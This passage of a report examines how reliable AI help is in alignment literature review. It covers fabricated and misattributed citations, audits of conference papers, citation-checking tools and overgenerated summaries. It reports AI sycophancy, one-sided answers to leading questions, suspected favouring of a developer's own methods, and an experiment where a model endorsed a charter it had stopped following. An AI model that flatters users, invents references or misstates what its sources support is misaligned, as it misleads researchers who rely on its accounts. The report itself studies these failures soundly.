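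Stolovitz was describing his own experience in 2025, not a test, and he wasn't writing about alignment. But there are two reasons to expect the same problem in alignment research. One is sycophancy, which Demski complained about in 2024. The other is that the search may favor passages that share the question's premise. If someone asks "Why does debate fail as a safety method?", the embedding of the question will probably be closest to passages that also say debate fails, so the model writes its answer from mostly critical passages. Someone who asks "Why is debate a promising safety method?" may get an equally well-cited answer for the opposite view.

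Checking the citations wouldn't reveal the problem, because every citation in both answers could be real and accurate. Asking the question both ways would reveal it, and asking for the strongest objection to the first answer might too. An agent could run these checks by itself if instructed to. People are most likely to ask a leading question when they have already made up their minds about a topic, and that is also when they have the least reason to ask it the other way.

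### Do models favor their developers' methods?

Demski noticed another kind of bias. Whenever he discussed alignment problems with Claude, it presented constitutional AI as the solution. Constitutional AI is Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written set of principles, partly by having an AI judge the model's answers. Claude's arguments for the method's relevance were sometimes incoherent. Demski also remembered Claude passionately defending the study of a neural network "weight by weight", a kind of work Anthropic does a lot of, over more theoretical approaches like his own.

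A commenter thought the training had caused the enthusiasm, because constitutional AI teaches a model to love its constitution. Demski believed that Anthropic had only wanted Claude to know some basic facts about itself. He suggested that Claude might have gone further because it had learned from human writing that people defend their own background. A more innocent explanation he offered was that Claude might have learned that someone who explains an idea in depth is usually enthusiastic about it.

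The charter experiment shows that something like this can happen. The model learned about the charter from documents written for the experiment, then discussed and endorsed it in ordinary chats. The version that had largely stopped following the charter endorsed it about as often as the version that still followed it. So training on documents about a set of rules can make a model endorse those rules, whether or not it follows them. But the rules were fictional and the models were not assistants recommending research, so the experiment didn't test whether Claude favors Anthropic's methods or ChatGPT favors OpenAI's.

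For current models, the bias is only a suspicion based on Demski's conversations with versions of Claude from 2024 or earlier. Giving models from several developers the same neutral questions and papers would be a better test than counting how often Claude cites Anthropic, because Anthropic publishes a lot of alignment research and a fair review would cite it often. If Claude recommended Anthropic's methods much more often than the other models did, and each of them did the same for its own developer, that would be good evidence of bias.

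### Who searches and who reads

Some researchers now disclose how they use AI. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* reports that its team used AI to find papers, which they then read themselves. They also used it to polish their writing, draft sections (mostly appendices), generate training documents, and help with research ideas and experiments under their supervision. They reviewed the final drafts.

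For literature review, this division of labor fits the first-hand reports well. The model searches for papers, which even its critics find useful, and the researchers judge the results. They may still miss a paper that the search didn't find, and it's unclear from the disclosure whether anyone also searched without AI.

*Automated alignment research abductively* describes handing most of the work to a research assistant called Liz Lemma, apparently an AI. The author found two papers, one on auctioning sponsored questions and one on incomplete contracts and AI alignment, gave them to the assistant, and said they had been thinking about chatbots whose interests differ from their users'. About half an hour later the assistant returned four complete papers, on topics such as chatbots that search too often because searches earn money. The author considered them well founded and well reasoned,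 though perhaps not perfect.

This is only the author's opinion. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* quotes Wentworth's warning that AI can produce bad alignment research that "looks fine at first glance". An expert may need much longer than half an hour to tell whether four papers like these are any good.

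## How often do models invent references, and do these reach published papers?

The reference list is the easiest part of a machine-written paper to check, because each cited work either exists or doesn't. Researchers have counted fabricated citations (references to works that don't exist) in model output and across millions of papers, but rarely in alignment writing specifically. So most of the figures below come from science in general or from machine learning, where much alignment work appears.

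### Why a model makes up references

A language model that writes from memory predicts likely text instead of looking anything up. References follow a rigid format, so it is easy to produce a convincing one from a few names of researchers in the field, a title made of the field's usual terms, a well-known conference and a year. The most likely continuation is usually correct when thousands of papers in the training data cite a work, but it may be a mixture of several works when only two do.

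Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, reports that a paper at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in machine learning, cited a work that doesn't exist. The reference was to "Progress in mechanistic interpretability: Reverse-engineering induction heads in GPT-2" by "Nanda, N.," dated 2023. It looks plausible because Neel Nanda is a well-known interpretability researcher who published related work that year, and the title sounds like something he might have written.

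In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for lists of references in 40 areas of computer science. They counted a reference as fabricated if no real paper had a title at least 90 percent similar. About half of the 331,809 references were fabricated by this measure. The rate ranged from 14 percent for a DeepSeek model to 95 percent for one from Tencent, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 22 percent and GPT-5 at 51 percent. The team checked 400 of the references counted as fabricated by hand and found that 392 had been classified correctly.

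The failure rate rose from 28 percent for references dated 2000 to 99 percent for those dated 2025, partly because the models had been trained on few or no papers from 2025. When the team repeated its requests, the models returned real references more consistently than fabricated ones, and the references they returned most often were to famous papers. A niche alignment topic with a few recent papers is therefore close to the worst case for a model without search.

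These rates overestimate what to expect in normal use. The models tested had to fill a list of fixed length even if they didn't know enough papers, and all of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

### What search fixes and what it doesn't

A model with a search tool can copy a reference instead of recalling it. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with search turned on. They gave each model the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for each paper's entry in BibTeX, a format many researchers use to store references.

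The models got 83.6 percent of fields (such as author, year and page numbers) right and invented only 1.8 percent. Most of the other errors were missing fields. Only 50.9 percent of the entries were correct in every field. Accuracy was 92.7 percent for famous papers, 82.0 percent for little-cited ones and 65.0 percent for papers from 2025 and 2026. The models searched in 97 percent of cases, so a failure to search doesn't explain the drop. They seem to have relied on memory for the details of famous papers and to have had trouble extracting the details of new ones from search results.

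The share of fully correct entries was much higher, at 78.3 percent, when a program fetched the official record and the models revised their entries to match it.

Models also appear to invent links. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links in answers from ten search-enabled systems. Depending on the system, between 3 and 13 percent of the links were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Those pages probably never existed, though some may have been real but never archived.

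The worst system, a research agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave 113 links per report, of which about 15 were apparently invented. For OpenAI's research agent, the share of apparently invented links was 3.5 percent. Rao and colleagues suspect that some agents blend the addresses of several pages they have retrieved, while others may be restricted to citing pages they opened. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool for testing links, the share of dead links in the final answers fell below 1 percent. A smaller model with the same tool kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected.

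The most reliable way to prevent invented references is to have ordinary code write them instead of the model. Aaron Tay, of Singapore Management University's library, explains how academic search tools can do this. The program labels each paper it retrieves, and the model cites papers by label. The code rejects any label that doesn't match a retrieved paper, then fills in the title, authors and link from the database. Tay checked 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind, and found no fabricated ones, though some had small errors from the database. A chatbot that retrieves from a fixed collection of alignment research could use the same method.

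This guarantees only that the paper is in the database. Whether it supports the sentence that cites it is a separate problem.

### The count across 2.5 million papers

Authors can catch fabricated citations before they publish, so the models' error rates don't show how many end up in papers. In the largest attempt to find out, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025, held in four archives. arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law) hold preprints. PubMed Central holds published biomedical papers, of which the team sampled 10 percent.

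The team looked for references whose titles don't exist:

1. It extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1 percent of references.
2. GPT-4o-mini removed entries that were probably not academic works, such as news articles. That left 2.33 percent unmatched.
3. The team extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search. That left 1.54 percent.
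4. It looked up the rest on Google Scholar, and accepted a title if there was a clear match or if several papers had cited the same title.

Many of the remaining references were real works that the databases lacked or the program had misread, so the team didn't try to judge them one by one. The unmatched rate had been fairly stable until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The team treated that earlier rate as the normal level of error and attributed the later excess to language models. For example, if 1.0 percent of references were unmatched before and 1.4 percent are now, the estimated fabrication rate is 0.4 percent, and any single unmatched reference has about a 29 percent chance of being fabricated.

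By August 2025, the estimated rates were:

| Archive | Fabricated share of references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four archives gained about 147,000 fabricated citations in 2025. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT came out. Zhao and colleagues think this may be because assistants had by then started searching and producing citations automatically.

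The method's main weakness is that it would also count anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 as fabrication. But the excess was larger in fields and papers whose wording suggested heavier use of language models, which supports the team's interpretation. The estimate may also be too low, because the method doesn't count real titles with invented authors, and its fourth step accepts a nonexistent paper once enough people have cited it. The second step matters most for alignment, because a program that discards non-academic sources will probably also discard made-up LessWrong posts.

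Papers in the team's sample had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27 percent means roughly 1,400 fabricated citations per 10,000 papers. Tay summarizes a letter in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, who also studied PubMed Central and found far fewer, about 51 per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025. They confirmed individual cases among references with a PubMed identifier, which an invented reference may well lack. The true number could be anywhere between the two, but both teams found a steep rise. In the *Lancet* data, one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated citation in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026.

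### Who makes the errors and who gets the credit

Less experienced authors and small teams produce more of the fabricated citations. On arXiv, last authors whose papers contained fabricated citations had published 62 percent fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. By 2025 the two groups were publishing about the same amount. Inexperienced authors are less likely to notice that a paper doesn't exist, and may also use language models more.

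The names in fabricated citations are often invented too. When they match real researchers, those researchers have published 69 percent more papers and received 58 percent more citations than those named in comparable real references. They are also somewhat more likely to have male names. One would expect this from a model that fills in the names it has seen most often, as in the Nanda example.

The real references in the affected papers also skewed toward prominent authors. Zhao and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, because they don't know which of those references came from a model. If models did cause the skew, it could affect what people read much more than fabricated citations do, since a language model recommends far more real papers than invented ones.

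Existing checks stop few of these errors. The team found several times as many fabricated citations in about 31,000 papers that arXiv's moderators had rejected as in accepted papers. But the moderators don't check reference lists systematically, and an estimated 78.8 percent of fabricated citations got through. The team also checked the journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3 percent of the fabricated citations were still there.

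### How many papers have one?

A rate of 0.39 percent sounds small, but papers have many references. If a paper has 40, and each has an independent 0.39 percent chance of being fabricated, the chance that the paper contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0039)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.14,

or about 14 percent.

The errors aren't independent, though, because an author who pastes in one unchecked reference from a chatbot has probably pasted in others. At this rate, 100 papers with 40 references each would contain about 16 fabricated citations in total. If the errors were independent, they would be spread over about 14 papers, but if the papers with fabricated citations averaged three each, there would be only about 5 such papers.

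Zhao and colleagues found that most of the increase came from papers in which only a small share of the references were unmatched, so a few terrible papers don't account for most of the problem, even though fabricated references cluster. Clustering also doesn't change the expected number of fabricated references a reader will meet. Someone who reads 20 arXiv papers with 40 references each will come across about three on average, though some readers will meet none and others a whole cluster.

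### Audits of machine learning conferences

Several teams have audited the conferences where machine learning and language technology researchers publish. Their results for 2025 look inconsistent until one compares what they counted:

| Audit | Conferences | What counted | Papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | NeurIPS | Citations that staff confirmed as probably invented or altered by AI | 1.1% with at least one |
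| *Phantom References* | NeurIPS and USENIX Security | Works that don't exist or have a substantially wrong author list | About 5% with at least two |
| *HalluCitation Matters* | ACL, NAACL and EMNLP | Works that don't exist or have at least two wrong key details | 2.6% with at least one |
| *GhostCite* | Eight machine learning and security venues | Titles that don't match any real work | 1.6% with at least one |

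GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text, scanned 4,841 NeurIPS papers and published a list of 100 fabricated citations from 53 of them. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, reports that the company found "hundreds", so the list may be incomplete. Ansari sorted the 100 into five types:

- **Total fabrication (66):** nothing in the reference matches a real work.
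- **Partial corruption (27):** real and invented details appear together, such as real co-authors with a paper they didn't write.
- **Identifier hijacking (4):** the arXiv number or link leads to a different paper.
- **Placeholder (2):** the reference is visibly unfinished, with an author called "Firstname Lastname", for example.
- **Semantic hallucination (1):** the title suits the field but doesn't exist. This is the Nanda case.

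The types of failure overlap, since most of the totally fabricated references also have plausible titles. Ansari emphasizes that all 100 citations showed more than one type of failure, but this result was built into the method, because Ansari, who did all the coding alone, assigned a primary and a secondary type to every citation. The practical advice to check that the title, authors, venue and link all belong to the same work still makes sense, because any one of them may be real even in a fabricated reference.

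Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, built a program called RefChecker that looks up each reference in several databases and searches the web for any it can't find. They ignored differences in venue, year and minor spelling, but still found that about one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 had at least two likely fabricated citations. That is several times the share of papers in which GPTZero found at least one. Part of the gap is probably because GPTZero's list is incomplete and it confirmed each case manually. RefChecker also counts references that list the wrong authors for a real paper, an error that a model that remembers titles well is likely to make. For example, ChatGPT 5.2 gave Stringhini and Blackburn (2026, *Is This the Real Life?*) the exact title of a well-known security paper with an invented list of authors.

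In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) studied nearly 18,000 papers from three conferences on language technology. They found 20 papers with a fabricated citation in 2024 and 275 in 2025. These totals are minimums because, to save work, they checked only references that seemed to come from arXiv or the field's own conferences, and stopped checking a paper after finding the first fabricated citation.

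This audit has the most direct evidence on alignment. At EMNLP 2025, the "Safety and Alignment in LLMs" area was among those with a higher proportion of affected papers. The area was new that year, and Sakai and colleagues suggest that new areas have trouble finding qualified reviewers. The result shows that the problem has reached alignment research, but one area at one conference, with a small number of affected papers, is not enough to show that alignment researchers are more careless than others.

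Some wrong references come from sources other than language models. Sakai and colleagues found that both Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar left out the first author of *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, a 2019 OpenAI paper on AI safety, so anyone who copied the entry repeated the error. Xu and colleagues found that 16 conference papers cited one paper on robustness under the same wrong title, and traced the error to the citation button on a reviewing website. Authors can also copy a fabricated citation from another paper. Ansari found one of the 100 NeurIPS cases in an earlier preprint, whose authors later corrected it.

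### Does one bad reference matter?

The NeurIPS board told Goldman that even if 1.1 percent of papers have incorrect references because of language models, "the content of the papers themselves are not necessarily invalidated". An author might have found a real paper and asked a chatbot only to format the reference. The BibTeX test shows that this can realistically produce a wrong entry, but formatting can't easily explain a reference to a paper that doesn't exist under any name.

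Ansari rejects this defense. A citation tells readers that earlier work supports a claim, lets them trace it and gives someone credit, and a fabricated one does none of these. Stringhini and Blackburn, who have chaired conference program committees, go further and call fabricated citations misconduct. In their view, people who can't trust a paper's references have little reason to trust the rest. The USENIX Security conference rejected 21 of 1,181 submissions without full review in its first round for 2026 because they cited papers that don't exist. According to Tay, arXiv may now ban authors for a year if there is clear evidence that they didn't check AI-written content. Sakai and colleagues oppose immediate penalties because authors may have copied the error from a database. They would rather give authors tools to check their references before they submit.

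The board is right about a typical experimental paper. If researchers trained a model and measured how often it deceived people, a mistaken reference in the background section doesn't change the result. The defense is weaker for literature reviews and conceptual work, where an author may cite a paper as having already answered an objection. If that paper doesn't exist, part of the argument is missing. The defense is also weaker for newcomers, who use reference lists to decide what to read next.

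### Checking whether a reference exists

Checking whether cited papers exist is cheap. Russinovich and colleagues scanned one conference's papers for about 4 cents each. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* describes CiteAudit, an open-source tool that uses five AI agents to extract references and compare them with databases and search results. It checks ten references in about two seconds and is 97.2 percent accurate.

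Ruling out false alarms is the most laborious part of checking for invented references. When Xu and colleagues audited 2.2 million citations for *GhostCite*, their program flagged 2,530 of them. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking these by hand, and only 29 percent turned out to be invalid. Most of the others were real papers, and the rest were websites and other non-academic sources.

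Because fabricated citations are rare, even an accurate checker raises more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a tool correctly classifies 97.2 percent of real references and the same share of fabricated ones, and 39 of 10,000 references are fabricated, as on arXiv. It would catch about 38 of the 39 but also flag about 279 real references, so only 12 percent of its warnings would be correct.

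Several flagged references in the same paper are much stronger evidence of fabrication than a single one. In the language technology audit, 5 percent of papers with one flagged reference contained a confirmed fabrication, compared with 61 percent of those with four and all ten papers with nine or more.

Asking a chatbot whether references are real is much less reliable than looking them up. Xu and colleagues gave their 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references, and the models averaged 38 percent correct, which is worse than guessing. According to The Decoder, the newer GPT-5.2 caught many fabrications but also flagged nearly half of the genuine references.

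Errors in reading PDF files can greatly inflate counts of fabricated citations. In January 2026, a preprint reported that 17 percent of the citations in 50 surveys on language models could not be traced. In November its author withdrew the claim. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, explains that the program used to check the citations had joined identifiers to the text after them, mistaken pieces of tables for references, and extracted nothing from 16 of the papers. None of the 939 citations it flagged was fabricated.

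İlter then read the references from the surveys' source files instead of the PDFs and found that 13 of 9,012, or 0.14 percent, were fabricated. This is lower than the 0.39 percent that Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv, but just two papers contained 11 of the 13, so one more such paper in the sample could have raised the rate considerably.

Nine of the 13 combined details of real works, which can help a reference pass simple checks. One gave the correct arXiv number for *Self-Refine*, a real paper, but invented the authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. A program that checks only whether the number exists would accept it, and one that compares titles might treat the difference as a minor variation.

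These checks are harder for alignment writing because it often cites forum posts. Stringhini and Blackburn's checker, HALLUCINATOR, searches eight scholarly databases and then the web. It gives a weaker label to items it finds only on the web, because a search result is less reliable than a database record. Forum posts will mostly get this label, so a reader of an alignment paper that cites twenty of them may have to check all twenty by hand. An agent could do most of this work by opening each link and comparing the post's title and author with the reference. If the reference has no link, a failed search may only mean that someone renamed or deleted the post.

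## Does a real citation support the claim attached to it?

A misattributed citation points to a real work that doesn't support the claim attached to it. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gives an example from a test of biomedical research agents. Asked about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines, a model reported that efficacy had stayed at about 91 percent and gave a paper's identifier. The figure was roughly right and the model named the right trial, but the identifier belonged to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine.

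In this test, real citations that didn't support their claims were far more common than fabricated ones. Of 4,863 citations, 0.7 percent (about 34) had identifiers that didn't lead to any source. Of the rest, 15.9 percent (about 770) didn't support their claims according to one AI judge, and 10.6 percent (about 500) according to a judge from a different family of models.

### How a citation can fail

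Suppose an assistant writes that debate keeps AI systems honest, and cites a forum post. The citation could be wrong in at least four ways:

- **The post contains nothing about the claim.** It is about debate, but only about how to recruit judges.
- **The post supports a weaker claim.** Its author found that debate helped judges in one experiment with short texts.
- **The post reports someone else's view.** Its author describes what supporters of debate believe and then argues against them.
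- **The post contradicts the claim.** Its author describes an experiment in which the dishonest side usually won.

A reader who opens the cited post will probably notice if it contradicts the claim. It is easier to miss that the claim is someone else's view, which the post criticizes, because the post's summary of that view may match the assistant's sentence almost word for word.

### Precision and recall

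The usual measures of support are citation precision (the share of citations that support their statement) and citation recall (the share of statements that their citations fully support). Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, define them exactly. For an answer with *N* citations and *M* statements about the world,

precision = (*F* + *P*) / *N* and recall = *S* / *M*.

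*F* is the number of citations that fully support their statement on their own. *P* is the number of citations that support part of a statement, where the statement's citations support all of it together but none does alone. *S* is the number of statements with full support. Statements without a citation still count in *M*.

Here is an invented answer of five sentences:

| Sentence | What the cited sources contain | Full support? |
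|---|---|---|
| "In a debate, two AIs argue opposite sides and a person judges." | A: a description of this setup | Yes |
| "Supporters think lies are hard to defend, and that judges can follow debates on topics they couldn't research." | A: the point about lies; B: the point about judges | Yes, from A and B together |
| "Experiments show that debate makes judges more accurate." | C: one experiment, in which debate helped only some judges | No, only partial |
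| "Debate will keep even a superhuman AI honest." | D: a critic's summary of what supporters think | No |
| "Most researchers now accept this." | No citation | No |

The answer has five citations, because A appears twice. One citation fully supports its sentence, and two others together fully support another, so precision is 3/5, or 60 percent. Two of the five sentences have full support, so recall is 40 percent.

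Small changes in the definition matter. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark that accepts partial support when measuring precision. If C also counted here, precision would be 80 percent.

Small changes in wording also affect the scores. If the fourth sentence began "Supporters think", source D would fully support it. Precision would rise to 80 percent and recall to 60 percent, even though the answer would still leave out the critic's objection.

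High precision doesn't make an answer useful, either. Liu and colleagues tested four search assistants, and those with higher precision tended to be rated less useful (a correlation of −0.96, though from only four systems). Bing Chat had the highest precision, partly because it copied from its sources. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied sentences about biological evolution.

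### What tests of assistants have found

"Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines" (2023) reports a test in which people checked the citations in answers to 1,450 queries. On average, 51.5 percent of sentences were fully supported by their citations (recall), and 74.5 percent of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Precision was lowest for open-ended essay questions (67.8 percent) and debate topics (70.3 percent), the two kinds of question most like those about alignment arguments.

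Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, built an automatic test called SourceCheckup and asked five models 1,200 medical questions. GPT-4 with web search did best, but about 30 percent of its statements were not supported by any source it listed, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. The test leniently passed a statement if any source in the answer supported it, even one cited for something else.

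More recent models still have this problem. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 130 research questions to 14 models, most of them with much better results on links than on facts. Five of the stronger ones scored as follows:

| Model | Link works | Source is on topic | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
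| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |

The last column may be too harsh. The AI judge failed citations it was uncertain about, as well as those whose source lacked or contradicted the claim. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the citation may not have been meant for all of them.

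Onweller and colleagues also varied how many searches and other tool calls a model could make. With a limit of 2 calls, sources supported 79 percent of GPT-5.4's claims and 80 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's. With a limit of 150, those figures fell to 17 and 58 percent. The team suspects that models mix up facts as sources accumulate. Models may also attempt more detailed claims when they have more material. Either way, the drop is a bad sign for literature reviews, which need many searches.

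The best evidence on contested questions comes from *DeepTRACE*, in which Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions, 168 of them about public controversies, to nine search assistants and research agents in August 2025. Between 40 and 80 percent of the research agents' citations supported their statements, with OpenAI's GPT-5 agent near the top at 79 percent. But 55 percent of that agent's answers to the questions about controversies gave only one side, as did 95 percent of those from Microsoft's Copilot. The GPT-5 agent even gave one-sided answers to opposite phrasings of the same question, a behavior Ben Stolovitz complained about in ChatGPT.

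Other tests give higher figures. Rao and colleagues mention one in which citation accuracy ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search. The results vary so much because the tests differ in their questions, judges and standards for support, so an average would mean little. None of these tests used alignment texts, and newer models may do better.

### Human authors make the same mistake

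Medical researchers have studied misattribution since long before language models existed. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* quotes a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, who warned that reference numbers may be "no more than the trappings of credibility".

Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies in which people compared about 32,000 citations with their sources. They estimate that 16.9 percent were wrong in some way and 8.0 percent seriously wrong. In one serious case, authors claimed that patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span, and cited sources that never mention the condition. In a minor case, authors reported a source's "42 abscesses in 40 patients" as 42 patients. Many of the studies also counted it as an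 error to cite a review for another paper's finding.

The error rate has not improved since the 1980s. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), the earlier version of the analysis, reported a rate of 25.4 percent, but most of the difference from the newer estimate comes from a change in the counting method. The new method gives 17.0 percent for the older studies.

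Jeong's test is the fairest comparison because it also covers biomedicine. Citing a paper that doesn't support the claim at all is the closest match to a serious error in the human studies. The agents did this 10.6 to 15.9 percent of the time, about 1.3 to 2 times the human rate of serious errors. The gap could easily be smaller or larger, because the human studies vary widely and relied on human judges. They also examined mostly published articles, which authors and editors had a chance to correct, while Jeong examined raw output. Nobody seems to have measured the human error rate in alignment writing.

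### Wiki Education's review

Wiki Education, which trains new Wikipedia editors, expected invented sources to be the main problem with machine-written articles. According to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026), the organization ran 3,078 new articles from its programs through an AI detector called Pangram, which flagged 178. About half the staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 checking the flagged articles.

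Only 7 percent of the flagged articles, about 12, had invented sources. More than two thirds failed verification, meaning they cited real, relevant-looking sources that didn't contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed. These results are much worse than those for research agents, perhaps because some chatbots wrote the text from memory and added sources afterward.

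The staff checked only flagged articles, so the review doesn't show how often articles by human writers fail the same test. Wiki Education concluded that checking machine-written articles takes its staff far longer than researching and writing them would. It still recommends AI for finding sources, which is also what alignment researchers find it most useful for.

### How automatic checks work

An automatic support check usually has four steps:

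1. A program splits the answer into statements. SourceCheckup, for example, turns one sentence with separate figures for men and women into two statements.
2. It pairs each statement with its citations and downloads the sources.
3. A language model reads each statement with its source and decides whether the source supports it.
4. The program counts the results.

Some checks use more than two labels. *CompareDR* (2026) instructs the model to distinguish support, partial support, contradiction and insufficient material. It also has the model judge whether the cited source supports the claim separately from whether the claim is true, so that evidence from a second source can't make a bad citation count as a good one.

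How often the model agrees with people depends on the material. On 284 medical pairs, SourceCheckup agreed with the majority of three doctors 88 percent of the time, more than the doctors agreed with each other on average. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a model that sorted citation failures into types agreed closely with human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.79 to 0.88). But on computer science reports, the model in Hwang and colleagues' study matched experts only 69 percent of the time on whether a claim had full support, and 75 percent of the time on whether a citation supported its claim. The model was usually more lenient than the experts.

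*Peerify* (2026) is closer to forum debates because it has models check peer reviewers' claims about papers. The best setups had an average F1 of only 0.45 to 0.50 across four labels, where 1 is perfect. One difficulty is distinguishing claims the evidence contradicts from claims it doesn't mention. In *LLMpedia* (2026), people disagreed with the AI judge most often about claims it had marked as refuted, because the evidence sometimes didn't mention those claims.

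As with checks for fabricated citations, false alarms add up when most citations are good. Suppose 15 percent of citations are bad and a judge correctly classifies 88 percent of the good ones and 88 percent of the bad ones. It will flag 13.2 percent of all citations correctly and 10.2 percent wrongly, so the measured error rate will be 23.4 percent instead of 15.

Using a more expensive model to check citations may not help much. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight models on 624 pairs and found no reliable difference in how well they judged factual support. However, six language models supplied the reference labels, so the comparison couldn't reveal mistakes that models share.

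Human experts also make mistakes when they check claims. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked doctoral students to check claims in research reports on their own specialties, and included hidden test claims with known answers. The students got 60.8 percent of the test claims right. Four fifths of the test claims contained planted errors, so the students probably went wrong in many cases by missing those errors. Their accuracy rose to 90.9 percent after three rounds of reviewing AI checkers' verdicts and reasons.

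### Why forum debates are hard to check

Support checks, like search, are harder when a writer explains a view before rejecting it. In the invented answer, a judge that sees only the critic's sentence about superhuman AI could easily mark it as support. *DEER* (2025) has a useful rule for human checkers, that the source's meaning in context must match the intent of the claim. A model can't apply that rule to a paragraph without the rest of the post.

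Authors also change their minds. A 2019 post may fully support a sentence about what its author thinks, even though the author abandoned that view in 2023. A check that compares the sentence only with the old post will miss the change. Huang and colleagues make a similar point about science, where a cited source may be outdated or disputed.

Corrections often appear in comments. For example, Scry's developer gave a mistaken figure for the share of EA Forum posts about AI, and the correction appears in the replies. Anyone who cites the developer's first comment for that figure is citing a real source that contains it, so a checker has to read the replies to find the error.

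In a better check for forum posts, the model would read the whole post, the comments and the date, and identify whose view the passage expresses. It would also search for later posts by the same author. Nobody seems to have tested such a check on alignment writing.

### What a reader has to open

A reader verifying a figure from an empirical paper has to find the passage in the paper itself, because an abstract or search excerpt may leave out the conditions. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) advises checkers to search for paraphrases as well as exact words. If the passage cites another work for the figure, the reader has to open that work too. To check a position in a forum debate, the reader also has to read the surrounding paragraphs, any edit notes, the comments, and sometimes the author's later posts.

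Simple checks take a few minutes. Annotators in the 2023 test of search assistants spent about four minutes on each short answer with citations. Hwang and colleagues' experts took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three long reports, and 90 minutes when they also scored the reports in detail and checked five to eight claims in each. The extra time is at most about three minutes per claim, but the experts were given excerpts from the sources.

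Huang and colleagues report that a difficult claim can take hours to check, and that even a slight mismatch in expertise slows people down. For example, a specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning had more trouble with a report on retrieval-augmented generation. The mismatch is much larger for a newcomer to alignment, so half an hour for a disputed position is probably optimistic.

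Checking a review's 100 citations at three minutes each would take five hours. Checking ten chosen at random would take half an hour. If 15 percent of the citations are bad, the chance of finding at least one among the ten is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 percent. A random sample is a good way to decide whether to trust the review, but a reader who wants to rely on a particular argument still has to check the citations behind it.

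Whoever supplies the text can do some of this work. Wiki Education now asks participants whose text Pangram flags to quote the source paragraph behind each claim, according to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026). Assistants could do the same, and Anthropic already offers programmers a feature that links an answer to exact passages in its sources. Readers then don't have to search for the passage, but they still need to read the text around it.

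## Do summaries drop the caveats?

Overgeneralization means stating a finding more broadly than the study supports. Suppose researchers report that a training method reduced sycophancy in one small model, and the summary reads "the method reduces sycophancy in AI systems." The summary identifies the paper, method and effect correctly but overstates the scope. Someone who opens the paper to check the citation may not notice the error, because the paper is about that method.

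The best-known measurements come from medicine and from models that are now old. Newer tests cover AI research, though not alignment specifically.

### A test of 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek, LLaMA 3.3 and several versions of Claude. The models summarized 100 abstracts from leading medical journals, 100 from general science journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, and 100 full articles on clinical studies. Two coders then marked a text as generalized if its conclusions included at least one of the following:

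- a generic claim, which describes a whole category without saying how many of its members it covers ("children like sweets" could mean some, most or all children)
- a result in the present tense, such as "the drug lowers blood pressure" instead of "the drug lowered blood pressure"
- advice about what people should do

They marked all other texts as restricted. A third researcher, who didn't know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them and mostly agreed (a kappa of 0.79 to 0.95).

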